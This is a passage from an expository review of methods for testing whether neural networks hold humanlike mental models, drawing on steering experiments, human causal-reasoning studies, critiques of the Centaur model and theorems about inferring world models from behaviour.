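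Often this does no harm, because the unnatural part of the change doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. Suppose researchers try to move the robot vacuum's represented position closer to the right wall and accidentally set it to 9 metres in a room 5 metres wide. If the robot stops, the strange value may have triggered some unrelated response. In that case the researchers would have learned nothing about how the robot normally steers, but they might wrongly conclude that it stopped because its model put it at the wall.

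Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their interventions to keep activations closer to natural ones, which preserved accuracy in a language model and improved results on new inputs in simpler tasks. They present this as a first step. Researchers can also change the represented position in small stages. As it moves from 2 to 2.5 and then to 3 metres, the robot's path should shift gradually, as it would after a real move. A sudden change in behaviour at some arbitrary distance would be suspicious.

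Checking more than one kind of behaviour helps with both problems. If a direction represents the weight of a plate, increasing the weight along that direction should change how far the network predicts a knock will move the plate, but not the colour it reports. An accidental pathway might produce one of the expected effects, but is unlikely to produce the right pattern across several questions.

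## Testing one internal state with all three tasks

A mental model uses one representation to answer several kinds of question, so changing that representation should change every answer that depends on it. Checking for this is a stronger test than any of the three tasks alone. Researchers first find where a network represents a latent variable, a property such as mass that a viewer has to infer because it isn't visible. They then change the represented value without changing the scene, and check whether the network's predictions, causal judgments and similarity ratings all shift as they should for an object with the new value.

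### A worked example

In this invented example, ball B rolls at speed 1 toward a barrier that gives way at a momentum (mass times speed) of 2. B gets through if it is heavy (mass 3, momentum 3) but not if it is light (mass 1, momentum 1). In a second clip, ball A hits B from behind and adds 1.5 to its momentum. (In a real collision, the amount would depend on B's mass.) B then gets through whether it is heavy (momentum 4.5) or light (momentum 2.5).

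The heavy and light balls look identical, so the network can work out B's mass only from an earlier scene in which B hits a stationary ball, which moves away faster if B is heavy. In the second clip, a screen has to hide B after the hit, because B's speed would reveal its mass (1.5 if heavy, 2.5 if light). A lamp comes on when B is through the barrier, which shows the outcome without revealing B's speed.

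If researchers show the network a heavy B but switch the internal mass to light, the network should stop predicting that B will get through alone. In the second clip, it should rate A as much more responsible for B getting through, since a light B would have failed without the hit. It should also rate the scene as more similar to other scenes with light balls.

The prediction changes from yes to no, while the judgment that A caused the passage changes from no to yes. A general bias toward saying yes would move both answers toward yes, so the opposite shifts rule it out.

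A model that allows for uncertainty also implies how large the shifts should be. Suppose the network's estimate of B's momentum has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The removal rule from the gate task defines A's causal strength as the chance that B would have failed without A, which is 1 minus the chance that B gets through alone.

| Internal mass of B | Chance that B gets through alone | Strength of A as a cause |
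|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The network might store whether B would get through alone and use that result for both the prediction and the causal judgment. Changing the stored result would then shift both answers in the same way as changing the mass. Researchers can tell which one they changed by varying the barrier. The table shows what should happen to B when the internal mass changes from heavy to light.

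| Barrier gives way at | B alone | B after A hits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Still gets through | Still gets through |
| 2 | Now stops | Still gets through |
| 4 | Still stops | Now stops |

A change in mass should have all of these effects, depending on the barrier. Switching a verdict about B alone would correctly change the answer in the first column when the barrier gives way at 2, but it would also change the answers at 0.5 and 4, which should stay the same.

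The similarity test can easily become circular. If researchers measure similarity from the activations they have just changed, the scene will have moved closer to the light-ball scenes whatever the network does with the information. Measuring it in a later layer of a transformer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because later layers carry forward much of what earlier layers contain. It is better to have the network give an answer, such as which of three scenes works differently from the others: the altered scene, an ordinary heavy-ball scene or an ordinary light-ball scene. The alteration should switch its choice from the light-ball scene to the heavy-ball one.

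### Studies that test part of the design

No published study appears to have changed one latent variable in a network and measured all three kinds of answer. The closest seems to be *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026), which changed one internal belief and measured two predictions that depend on it.

They trained 45 very small transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences of symbols. Three symbols at a time represented a cause and its two effects in random order, and the network had to predict each next symbol. In terms of the plates, suppose that a cat jumps on the table on half of all evenings. It tends to break plates and spill milk, and each effect matches what the cat did with probability *p* = 0.9. Someone who sees broken plates should believe with probability 0.9 that the cat jumped. The probability of spilled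 milk is then

P(milk) = *p* × P(cat) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − P(cat)) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

If something lowers belief in the cat to 0.5, the probability of spilled milk should also fall to 0.5. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that tracked belief in the cause. Moving the activations along it shifted the predictions for the cause and the unseen effect together, closely following this formula. The match was best when *p* was 0.9, the highest value they used.

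They also never trained each network to infer the cause from both effects in one of the three sets of symbols. The network could still do this fairly well using what it had learned from the other two sets, although it gave two agreeing effects less weight than it should have.

This is good evidence that one internal state can control two answers in the right proportions. But both answers are predictions of the next symbol, and the networks never judged causes or similarity. The data also can't show that the shared variable causes both effects, because the same probabilities would arise if the first effect produced the supposed cause, which then produced the second.

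Research on larger video networks has tested less of this design. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction to the middle layers of VideoMAE made it judge videos as more or less physically plausible, depending on the sign. This changes only one kind of answer, and plausibility is closer to a judgment than to a property such as mass. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a harder prediction test, in which researchers edit a recurrent network's state once and the network must then predict the altered future by itself.

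A network might also represent mass in a form that is hard to change cleanly. Joseph and colleagues found that controlling the direction of motion in video networks required coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions. If mass is similarly spread out, changing a single dimension might shift the prediction without changing the causal judgment, even though both depend on the same representation.

Joseph and colleagues also disrupted a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different places and times. The networks became worse at detecting impossible events and at tasks that depend on the order of frames, but their recognition of objects in photographs hardly changed. Damage like this can show that two tasks share machinery, but to show that they share a variable, researchers need to change its value and check that the answers in each task shift in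 the specific way expected for that task.

### What people learn while predicting

Researchers can't change a variable inside a person's head. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead trained people on one question and then unexpectedly asked them another. Their three experiments tested whether people learn a causal model or a feature-based mapping.

In the first experiment, 482 people predicted whether black or white cubes and cylinders would turn on a machine. In three of the four groups, only shape or only colour mattered. Two of these groups completed 16 trials before the researchers unexpectedly asked which of four objects they had just seen. About 45% chose correctly, and 30% chose an object that differed only in the irrelevant feature. For example, if all cubes turned on the machine, someone might remember a white cube instead of a black one. People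 made this mistake more often than they mistook a cube for a cylinder of the same colour. The difference was significant in the group that hadn't seen the outcome of the last trial (*p* = 0.01) but not quite in the group that had (*p* = 0.06).

People who had completed only two trials remembered the object better. Neither they nor people for whom both features mattered showed a significant preference between the two mistakes. Learning what was relevant had apparently made people worse at remembering other details.

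The second experiment used films of a cube sliding down a ramp and stopping at one of four positions. The colours of the cube and the ramp indicated how much friction each had. The 359 participants learned to predict whether the cube would cross a finish line, which was usually between positions 2 and 3. Both frictions affected exactly where the cube stopped, but only one determined whether it crossed the line.

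The researchers then asked exactly where each cube would stop. In the group with 16 practice trials, people were usually right about the side of the line but often wrong about the position. When the correct position was next to the line and people chose a neighbouring position instead, an estimated 90% of these choices were on the correct side. For another group, the line was between positions 3 and 4. When the correct position was 2, these people were more likely to choose 3 than 1, the opposite of the usual mistake. The films were essentially the same, so the errors depended on what people had been trying to predict.

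Shin and colleagues accept that neither experiment rules out a feature-based mapping. Someone who had learned only that red cubes cross the line would also have paid little attention to the ramp. Misremembering and wrong predictions therefore show that people simplify, but not that the simplified version is causal.

The third experiment tested this using unfamiliar scenes. Its 239 participants saw still pictures of where each cube started and ended, but didn't see how it moved. The cube always ended to the right of the ramp. For about half the participants, the ramp sloped down to the right ("forward"), so the cube could have slid there. For the others, it sloped down to the left ("backward"), so something else must have moved the cube. Both groups learned equally well, reaching about 80% accuracy.

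They then predicted what would happen with new cubes or ramps, including ramps that faced the other way. Shin and colleagues considered three explanations people might have formed. The table shows where a cube should end up according to each explanation, and how many people gave answers that all fit it.

| Explanation | Forward ramp | Backward ramp | People trained on forward ramps | People trained on backward ramps |
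|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube slides down | Right | Left | 95 | 7 |
| Someone pushes it toward the line | Right | Right | 6 | 27 |
| The ramp pushes it up | Left | Right | 0 | 45 |
| None of these consistently | – | – | 19 | 40 |

The causal model in the paper initially gives strong weight to the explanation that cubes slide, but drops it if a cube ends up on the wrong side of a backward ramp. The other two explanations predict the same outcome for backward ramps but different outcomes for forward ones. The model therefore correctly predicts that people trained on backward ramps will be divided when they see a forward ramp.

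Across all the answers, the causal model correlated with people's choices at 0.97 and the feature-based model at 0.96. The fits are almost equally good, though the causal model needed only 7 adjustable numbers instead of 16. More importantly, turning the ramp around reversed people's answers almost completely after training on forward ramps but only partly after training on backward ones, whereas the feature-based model predicted an equal reversal in both groups.

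A feature-based model with an extra feature for unfamiliar ramp directions could probably fit this difference too, but something would have to make it treat the two groups differently. The first group's training examples fitted two simple rules equally well, that cubes end up on the right or that they end up on the low side of the ramp. For the second group, the two rules were "on the right" and "on the high side". Almost all of the first group chose the low side, while the second group was divided. Knowing that objects slide downhill explains this, but the training examples alone do not.

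People also applied what they had learned about friction to new scenes. If the cube's friction had mattered during training, most people expected the more slippery cube to go farther on an unfamiliar ramp, whichever way it faced. They were much less sure which of the familiar ramps would send a new cube farther, because the ramp's friction hadn't mattered.

### Adapting the experiment to networks

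A vision-language model could receive the pictures from the third experiment as a series of examples with feedback, followed by the new scenes. The memory question from the first experiment would suit a recurrent network better than a transformer, because a transformer can normally access every picture in its prompt, while a recurrent network has to carry forward a summary of earlier pictures.

A network could match people's answers to the ramp questions just by learning from its training data that objects usually end up on the low side of a ramp, without representing why. Researchers could test whether it represents a cause by giving it two sets of examples. In the first, cubes end up on the right whichever way the ramp faces, as if someone were pushing them. In the second, they always end up on the high side, as if the ramp were launching them. The researchers would then find the activations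 that distinguish the two explanations and copy them from the network's run on the second set into its run on the first.

After this change, the network should predict that a cube on a forward ramp will end up on the left instead of the right. Its prediction for a backward ramp should stay the same, because both explanations give the same answer. It should also attribute more of the cube's movement to the ramp and less to the push. When asked which scenes work the same way, it should group this scene with a spring-loaded toy instead of with someone shoving a box. The latent variable here is the kind of mechanism, and the same design could test friction.

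A negative result might only mean that the network's training didn't require it to learn the variable. People kept little information about friction when it didn't affect their task, and a network trained only to predict whether a cube crosses a line might do the same. The training should therefore include outcomes that depend on the variable the researchers plan to change.

### How consistent people are between tasks

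People may not pass a strict version of the joint test either. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) gave 32 students three tasks involving a ball on a swinging pendulum. In one, the students placed a bucket to catch the ball after the cord broke. In another, they chose when to cut the cord so the ball would land in a fixed bucket. Finally, they drew the path the ball would take.

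A model that applied Newton's laws with some uncertainty correlated with the students' average catches at 0.988 and with their average releases at 0.998. It also explained 24 of the 32 students better than any of four mistaken rules did. But only seven students drew paths roughly consistent with correct physics. Students' catches predicted their own drawings poorly (an average correlation of 0.17), although they predicted the same students' other catches fairly well (0.52).

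The drawings were on paper, whereas the pendulum in the other tasks moved. In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the path on a screen, and about half of them saw the pendulum swing first. Seeing it swing changed their ideas about the ball's speed but didn't make their paths more accurate overall. At the top of the swing, where a released ball drops straight down, 24% of those who saw a still picture were right, compared with 6% of those who had seen it move.

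If people use different knowledge for catching and drawing, it seems unfair to require a network to use the same representation for every task. It is best to measure how consistent people are and use that as the standard for humanlike consistency. In the barrier example, experimenters can't directly change a person's internal estimate of B's mass, but they can change the earlier scene that shows how heavy B is. Suppose that changing B from heavy to light in that scene lowers people's predictions by 68 points on a 100-point scale. The simple model implies that their causal ratings should rise by 68 points. If the ratings rise by only 45, a network with the same two shifts is as consistent as people are.

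Researchers also shouldn't expect errors in different tasks to match. Students' errors in catching and releasing correlated at only 0.35, yet the same physical model predicted both sets well (0.92 and 0.93). Catching involves uncertainty about where the ball will land, while releasing also involves errors of timing, so one model of the pendulum can produce different mistakes in the two tasks.

The drawings are harder to reconcile with a single model. Smith and colleagues think that people probably simulate when catching and releasing but use simple verbal rules when drawing. They also consider that people may draw from the same simulation, with much more noise. A network could similarly have a physical model for prediction and verbal rules for explaining causes. If changing the internal mass shifted its predictions and similarity ratings but not its causal judgments, the network could still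 have a model that serves two of the tasks. If only the predictions shifted, there would be no evidence that the network uses one representation for several kinds of question.

### Controls

Several precautions would make a joint test more convincing:

- Researchers should locate the variable using one set of scenes and test it on others, with new objects and barriers. Shin and colleagues used grey cubes and ramps that people hadn't seen before.
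- Scenes with different masses should look the same except for the event that reveals the mass. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) proposes simulated videos of this kind for video networks, varying mass, friction or gravity while keeping the appearance constant. If colour has to indicate mass, experimenters should swap the colours in half of the tests, as Shin and colleagues did.
- Each question should have several wordings, including some that reverse the answer. After the switch to a light ball, "Will B get through?" should change from yes to no, while "Will the barrier stop B?" should change from no to yes.
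- Each question needs a separate run. A network that has just written that B would fail alone could use that sentence to answer the causal question. People's answers in the gate task showed a similar order effect.
- If a network needs trained readouts, researchers should fit one for each task, using only unaltered scenes. A readout trained on all three tasks, or on altered activations, could itself learn how the answers ought to shift together.
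- Researchers should record in advance which answers will change, in which direction and by how much, as well as which should stay the same. Shin and colleagues registered their predictions for all three experiments, and some turned out to be wrong. For example, they had expected that four practice trials with the ramps would be too few to produce systematic errors, but people made them anyway.

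## What a match with human answers shows about mechanism

Few researchers have changed a network's internal state and checked several kinds of answer. Most claims that a network has a mental model rest on a simpler argument:

1. People use mental models to do this task.
2. The network gives the same answers as people.
3. Therefore, the network uses a mental model too.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) explains this problem for the opposite inference. Neuroscientists often find that a network's activity correlates with brain activity and conclude that the brain works as the network does. Both inferences need the extra premise that systems whose answers match also work in the same way.

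Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes, on reflection, that only systems that work in the same way can give matching answers. Image classifiers can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that people can't see, so they evidently don't recognise objects quite as people do. Yet their answers to ordinary photographs often match people's. The converse, that systems that work in the same way give matching answers, is much more plausible. But using it to infer a shared mechanism from a match would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a cat's jump would explain broken plates, but something else could have broken them.

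Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks, one clockwork and one digital, that look identical from the outside and both show the right time. You could not learn how one works by opening the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job.

The first premise, that people use mental models, is also uncertain, because the evidence for it is mostly behavioural too. In Shin and colleagues' ramp experiment, for example, a feature-based model fitted people's choices almost as well as a causal one.

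### Evidence short of proof

The best reply is that scientists rarely have proof of a mechanism, and a match can still make one more probable. How much more depends on whether rival explanations also predicted the match:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | mental model) / P(match | rival)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The figures below are only an illustration, based on an assumed 20% chance, before any test, that a network simulates the scene and an 80% chance that it uses a feature-based mapping.

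| Test | P(match) if it simulates | P(match) if it uses a mapping | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it simulates, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate clips | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Brick pairs | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 67% |
| Brick pairs, after training on people's ratings of similar pairs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 22% |

The ordinary clips barely change the odds because both mechanisms would probably match people's answers. The last row shows why training on human answers weakens the evidence. This training adjusts a network's weights until its answers resemble people's, whatever mechanism produces them, so a later match mostly shows that the training worked. Testing on new items helps only if a mapping learned from the old items would get the new ones wrong.

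Researchers also can't multiply by 8 again for each further set of brick pairs, because the results aren't independent. A mapping that happened to work for the first set would probably work for the second. Shared errors don't establish the mechanism either, because they can have crude causes, as with people's tendency to associate the two causes in a collider.

Guest and Martin warn that the premises of a probabilistic argument have to be true, just as those of a deductive argument do. A likelihood ratio of 8 means little if it rests on a guess that a network that can only map features to answers has a 0.10 chance of passing the brick test. Researchers could estimate that chance by training many such networks and counting how many pass.

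### A network trained on people's syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises that share a term, such as "All of the artists are bakers" and "Some of the bakers are chemists". Nothing follows from these premises about artists and chemists, because the bakers who are chemists may not be artists. Concluding that some of the artists are chemists is a tempting mistake. On Johnson-Laird's theory, people who make it stop at their first mental model, while those who avoid it find a counterexample.

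For each of the 64 standard syllogisms, a 2012 meta-analysis gives the share of people who chose each of nine responses (eight possible conclusions and "no valid conclusion"). In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) trained small networks to predict these shares. One network had two separate pathways that both received the premises. The "intuition" pathway had four hidden units. The "deliberation" pathway had five groups of four units and a learned gate that set how much each group contributed. Anthony compared this network with a plain network that had one layer of 64 hidden units. He trained and tested each network five times, each time holding out a different set of about one-fifth of the syllogisms for testing, until he had tested it on all 64.

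| | Adjustable numbers | Correlation with people on held-out syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |
| Plain network | 2,505 | 0.71 |

The deliberation pathway reliably beat the intuition pathway (*p* = 0.01). Its advantage was largest on "no valid conclusion", where the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.71. This fits the theory, since rejecting a tempting conclusion should require a counterexample. But the deliberation pathway also has nearly three times as many adjustable parameters, which could explain the difference. The deliberation pathway did better than the plain network in four of the five rounds, but this advantage was not reliable (*p* = 0.19), and five rounds are too few to detect a moderate one.

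Anthony also removed the groups of units one at a time after training. In the run he examined, removing one group lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another changed almost nothing. This doesn't show that any group searches for counterexamples. Anthony says that the deliberation pathway doesn't construct alternative models, look for counterexamples or revise a conclusion. He claims only that a small network can show a useful division of labour, with "reasoning-like internal structure".

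Two very different procedures can fit people's answers about equally well overall. The program mReasoner, which builds models and searches for counterexamples, has reached a correlation of about 0.80 on the same 64 syllogisms as Anthony's networks. Its figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs, because it doesn't come from held-out syllogisms, and the systems might differ on individual items. Anthony's networks had also trained on human responses, and the held-out syllogisms almost certainly combined premises that the networks had already seen in other pairs.

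### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes a far larger attempt to learn from human answers. It presents Centaur, an existing language model trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Centaur predicts what a participant will choose next. According to a critique called *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

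The *Nature* paper presents its predictive model, Centaur, as a first step toward a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur is heading toward a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur specifies no cognitive mechanisms, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. If so, its good fit to human data is weak evidence about how people think or whether Centaur thinks in the same way, though it may still have learned something about human cognition.

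One of the experiments, the two-step task, bears directly on mental models. A first choice leads to one of two places, where a second choice may earn a reward. Suppose button A usually opens the kitchen and occasionally the garage, while button B does the reverse. Someone presses A, ends up in the garage and finds money there. A person who repeats rewarded choices, a strategy psychologists call model-free, will press A again, but a person who uses a model of the buttons will press B, because B usually leads to the garage. The second strategy is called model-based, and people vary in how much they use each.

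When Centaur made its own choices in this task, the balance between the two strategies varied much as it does among people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges this match but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices with a model. Its design does lack one, but a network can learn a procedure that nobody built into it. The match in behaviour can't show whether Centaur learned this one, since training on human choices would tend to produce the match either way. To find out, researchers would have to locate where Centaur represents which button leads where, change that representation, and see whether its first choices change.

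*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur needs a description of the task to predict people's behavior. Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which it predicted people best. In one, people decide which trees to plant in which garden. The usual input is a set of instructions followed by a record of each trial, including what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they earned. Liu and Ding removed or replaced parts of this text and compared Centaur's predictions with those of cognitive models designed for each task.

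| Input to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Record of trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Record of trials, with a false instruction always to choose J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last response, and doesn't truly understand the instructions. The first two results only weakly support this. The record describes the trees and the payoffs, so a good reader could work out much of the task from it. It also shows people pressing keys other than J, so a system trained to predict them would probably do better by ignoring the false instruction.

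The third and much stronger result is that Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks without any description of what people were choosing between. Outperforming a cognitive model therefore doesn't require representing the task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text on all four tasks, so it makes some use of the text that was removed.

In other tests, Centaur behaved outside the normal human range. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report reposted by Kritik Bakis, describes these tests by Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for most people, and gave response times of one millisecond when prompted to. These results suggest that Centaur doesn't share human limits on memory and reaction time, but a mental model needn't have those limits, so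 the results aren't evidence against one. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about a newer critical study by publication.

### Published experiments in the training data

Centaur was deliberately trained on human answers. Other language models may have learned from such answers by accident, because their training text may include published experiments and their results, which researchers call contamination.

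It adds recall as a third explanation to the earlier illustration. Suppose that the chances before the test are 20% for simulation, 60% for a mapping and 20% for recall, and that recall would match people on the brick pairs as often as simulation would. After a match,

P(simulation) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.42

If new clips reduce the chance of a match through recall to 0.1, the result is 0.67 again.

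New items are therefore the obvious remedy, but a network may still have learned the general finding. For example, its training text may have included the finding that people judge A to have prevented B from going through the gate only when B's path was clear. The network would still have to infer whether the path was clear in a new clip, which is much of what the test is meant to measure. But in the collider task, the textbook pattern alone could be enough to match human answers.

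Experimenters can also change a detail so that the published answer becomes wrong. If A knocks B away from a gate that was locked all along, a network that recalls the published answer will still output that A prevented B from going through. The experimenters then need new human ratings, because people might not respond to the lock as expected.

Another option is to use experiments published after a model's training data ends. That date is hard to verify for models whose developers don't disclose their data, and a new experiment may closely follow an old one. Asking a model to recite the original materials is less useful. If it can, they were in its training data, but a model that can't may still have learned the result without the wording.

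Tests like Liu and Ding's leave out of the prompt the information needed to reach the human answers. If a model still gives those answers, it must be producing them some other way, but the test can't show whether it used recall or another shortcut. The test can also miss recall, because a model might need to see the full scene to recognise a published experiment.

### When a network fails

A mismatch with human answers shows that a network has no humanlike model, provided that a network with such a model would answer as people do. This condition assumes that the network can see the scene, understand the question and give its answer in the required form. Guest and Martin point out that researchers rarely draw this conclusion from a mismatch in practice. When a network departs from human behaviour, they tend to say that it needs different training or an extra component.

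Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who can do arithmetic may still fail a test printed too faintly to read. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human-machine comparisons* (2020). Several failures in earlier sections may have been ones of performance, since some models couldn't detect which way the balls were moving and others may have had trouble with the required format.

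Researchers can check for each obstacle, but the checks can also make a network look more competent than it is.

| Possible obstacle | Check | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor vision | Describe the scene in words | The description may reveal what the network should infer, such as that the brick blocks B's path |
| Odd wording | Ask the question in several ways | One version may succeed by luck |
| Unsuitable response format | Ask which of two clips shows the stronger cause, instead of asking for a number | Guessing is right half the time |

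In the illustration with two explanations, a network that simulates would fail the brick test 20% of the time, and one that uses a mapping would fail 90% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the chance that the network simulates from 20% to about 5%. But if the network can't detect the brick, it will almost certainly fail whether it simulates or uses a mapping, so the chance that it simulates stays close to 20%.

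However, hidden competence can't excuse every failure. If poor vision is the problem, the network should do better when given the balls' positions and speeds in words. If it still fails, poor vision is a much less likely explanation.

### What behaviour can settle in principle

Real experiments provide limited data. Several mathematical results concern what someone could learn about an agent's world model from unlimited data on its behaviour.

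Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that behaviour can reveal a great deal about a sufficiently capable agent. By a world model, they mean a set of probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and the probabilities never change.
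- The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to push a swing door that opens on 70% of attempts. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in 20 pushes. If it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. It can't influence the door, so only the first turn matters. Turning right is better when *k* is 13, with a 61% chance of success, and turning left is better when *k* is 14, with a 58% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch from right to left when *k* reaches 14 out of 20 can estimate that the door opens about 70% of the time.

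Richens and colleagues show that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *P* is the true probability. With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for one that can handle 101. They also prove that behaviour reveals none of these probabilities if an agent is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action.

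Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or sometimes act at random. For random agents, *δ* must be below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, so it would meet a looser standard even though its choices gave no information about the door.

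These theorems don't apply directly to a network that only rates clips or chooses the odd one out, because those tasks don't show that it can achieve long sequences of goals. They also leave open how an agent works. A huge lookup table that listed the right action for every history and goal would meet the assumptions, so an observer could recover the door's probability from it. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Li and colleagues' definition is stricter in this respect, because it depends on what is inside the network.

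In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an agent's past behaviour determines what it will do when the environment changes. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal world model, so their results can't be evidence that it has one. They also assume that it chooses whatever it expects to give the best outcome, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in its original environment.

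Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones. Their formulas give these chances of a good outcome:

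| | Original patients, both models | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model would choose treatment 1 for the original patients, so those decisions don't show which model it has. For the new patients, it would choose treatment 1 with the first model and treatment 0 with the second. Richens and colleagues' method wouldn't distinguish the two models, because they give the same probabilities for what follows each treatment in the original environment. Their predictions differ for what would happen if something other than the treatment set the patient's blood pressure.

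In other cases, an observer can use past behaviour to rule out some decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the original environment. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any.

Counterfactual beliefs can be even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it believes a person would have had the same outcome, or even nearly the same, if they had belonged to another group. The gate task also depends on a counterfactual belief, about what ball B would have done without ball A. A network's answer when asked this directly can reveal something about that belief, but its success at predicting ordinary collisions may not.

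Behaviour is more informative if the agent's beliefs are also correct in other environments where experimenters have changed some of the relevant variables. If the medical AI correctly predicted the effects of both treatments when a drug set the patient's blood pressure, we could rule out one of the two models.

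## Whether passing would show understanding

Suppose that a network passed every test described so far. It judges new collisions as people do, groups scenes by how they work and predicts where the balls will go. When researchers change the mass it represents for one ball, all three kinds of answer shift as they should. Someone might draw any of three conclusions:

- The network represents how the situation works.
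- It reasons about the situation as people do.
- It understands the situation.

Passing these tests would be strong evidence that a network represents the situation, at least in Li and colleagues' sense of a world model. It would not show that the network reasons as people do, because the network could reach the same answers through a different mechanism, or use a sound model in a way that no person does. Whether the network understands the situation depends partly on what understanding is.

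### Three steps for comparing a program with people

In *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) propose treating a program as a participant in psychology experiments to find out whether it reasons as people do. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Johnson-Laird and Ragni consider this test obsolete because chatbots can pass it without, in their view, reasoning as people do.

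The first step tests the program on inferences where people depart from standard logic. When people learn that it is cold or cloudy, they conclude that possibly it is cold. The standard logics of possibility don't allow this, because the premise would also be true if it were cloudy and could not be cold. These logics do allow the inference from "possibly it is hot" to "possibly it is hot or humid or both", but people reject it because nothing in the premise suggests humidity. Johnson-Laird's theory accounts for both responses by holding that people build models only of the possibilities that the premises refer to.

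Another of their examples seems less useful. People who read that few customers ate steak or sole conclude that few ate steak, but they reject the same inference when "most" replaces "few". Everyone who ate steak is among those who ate steak or sole, so a program could get both answers right by counting, without building models of possibilities.

A program fails at this stage if its answers differ from people's, but failing it is premature if it may have misread the question. A pass also means little if a language model's training text included the published experiments. But Johnson-Laird and Ragni don't treat a pass as proof, and they go on to test whether the program understands its own reasoning. The experimenter asks whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that Ann is intelligent or rich, or both. If the program rejects this valid inference, as people do, the experimenter asks why. A humanlike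 answer would be that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.

This second step is weak evidence about a language model. Its training text is full of people explaining themselves, so it may produce a good explanation whatever led to its first answer. People's own accounts aren't fully reliable either. Most students in the pendulum experiments caught the ball as if they knew the physics, then drew the wrong path for it. To check a network's explanation, researchers could find the activations that represent whether the premise supports the conclusion that Ann is rich, and change them. If the explanation is true, the network should then accept the inference.

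The third step is to examine the program's source code. Johnson-Laird and Ragni would find it decisive if the code had the main parts of existing programs that simulate human reasoning: a fast intuitive system, a slower one that can withdraw conclusions when evidence refutes them, and a system that adjusts the meaning of words such as "or" to the context. A program that works on quite different principles fails. If the program relies on deep learning, they call the answer "equivocal", at least until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons. A neural network's code describes its layers and training, but any reasoning it does depends on its weights.

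### How much researchers can explain

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's weights and activations do, could provide the missing explanation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review its findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three grades of understanding.

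*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only when the input was about the bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

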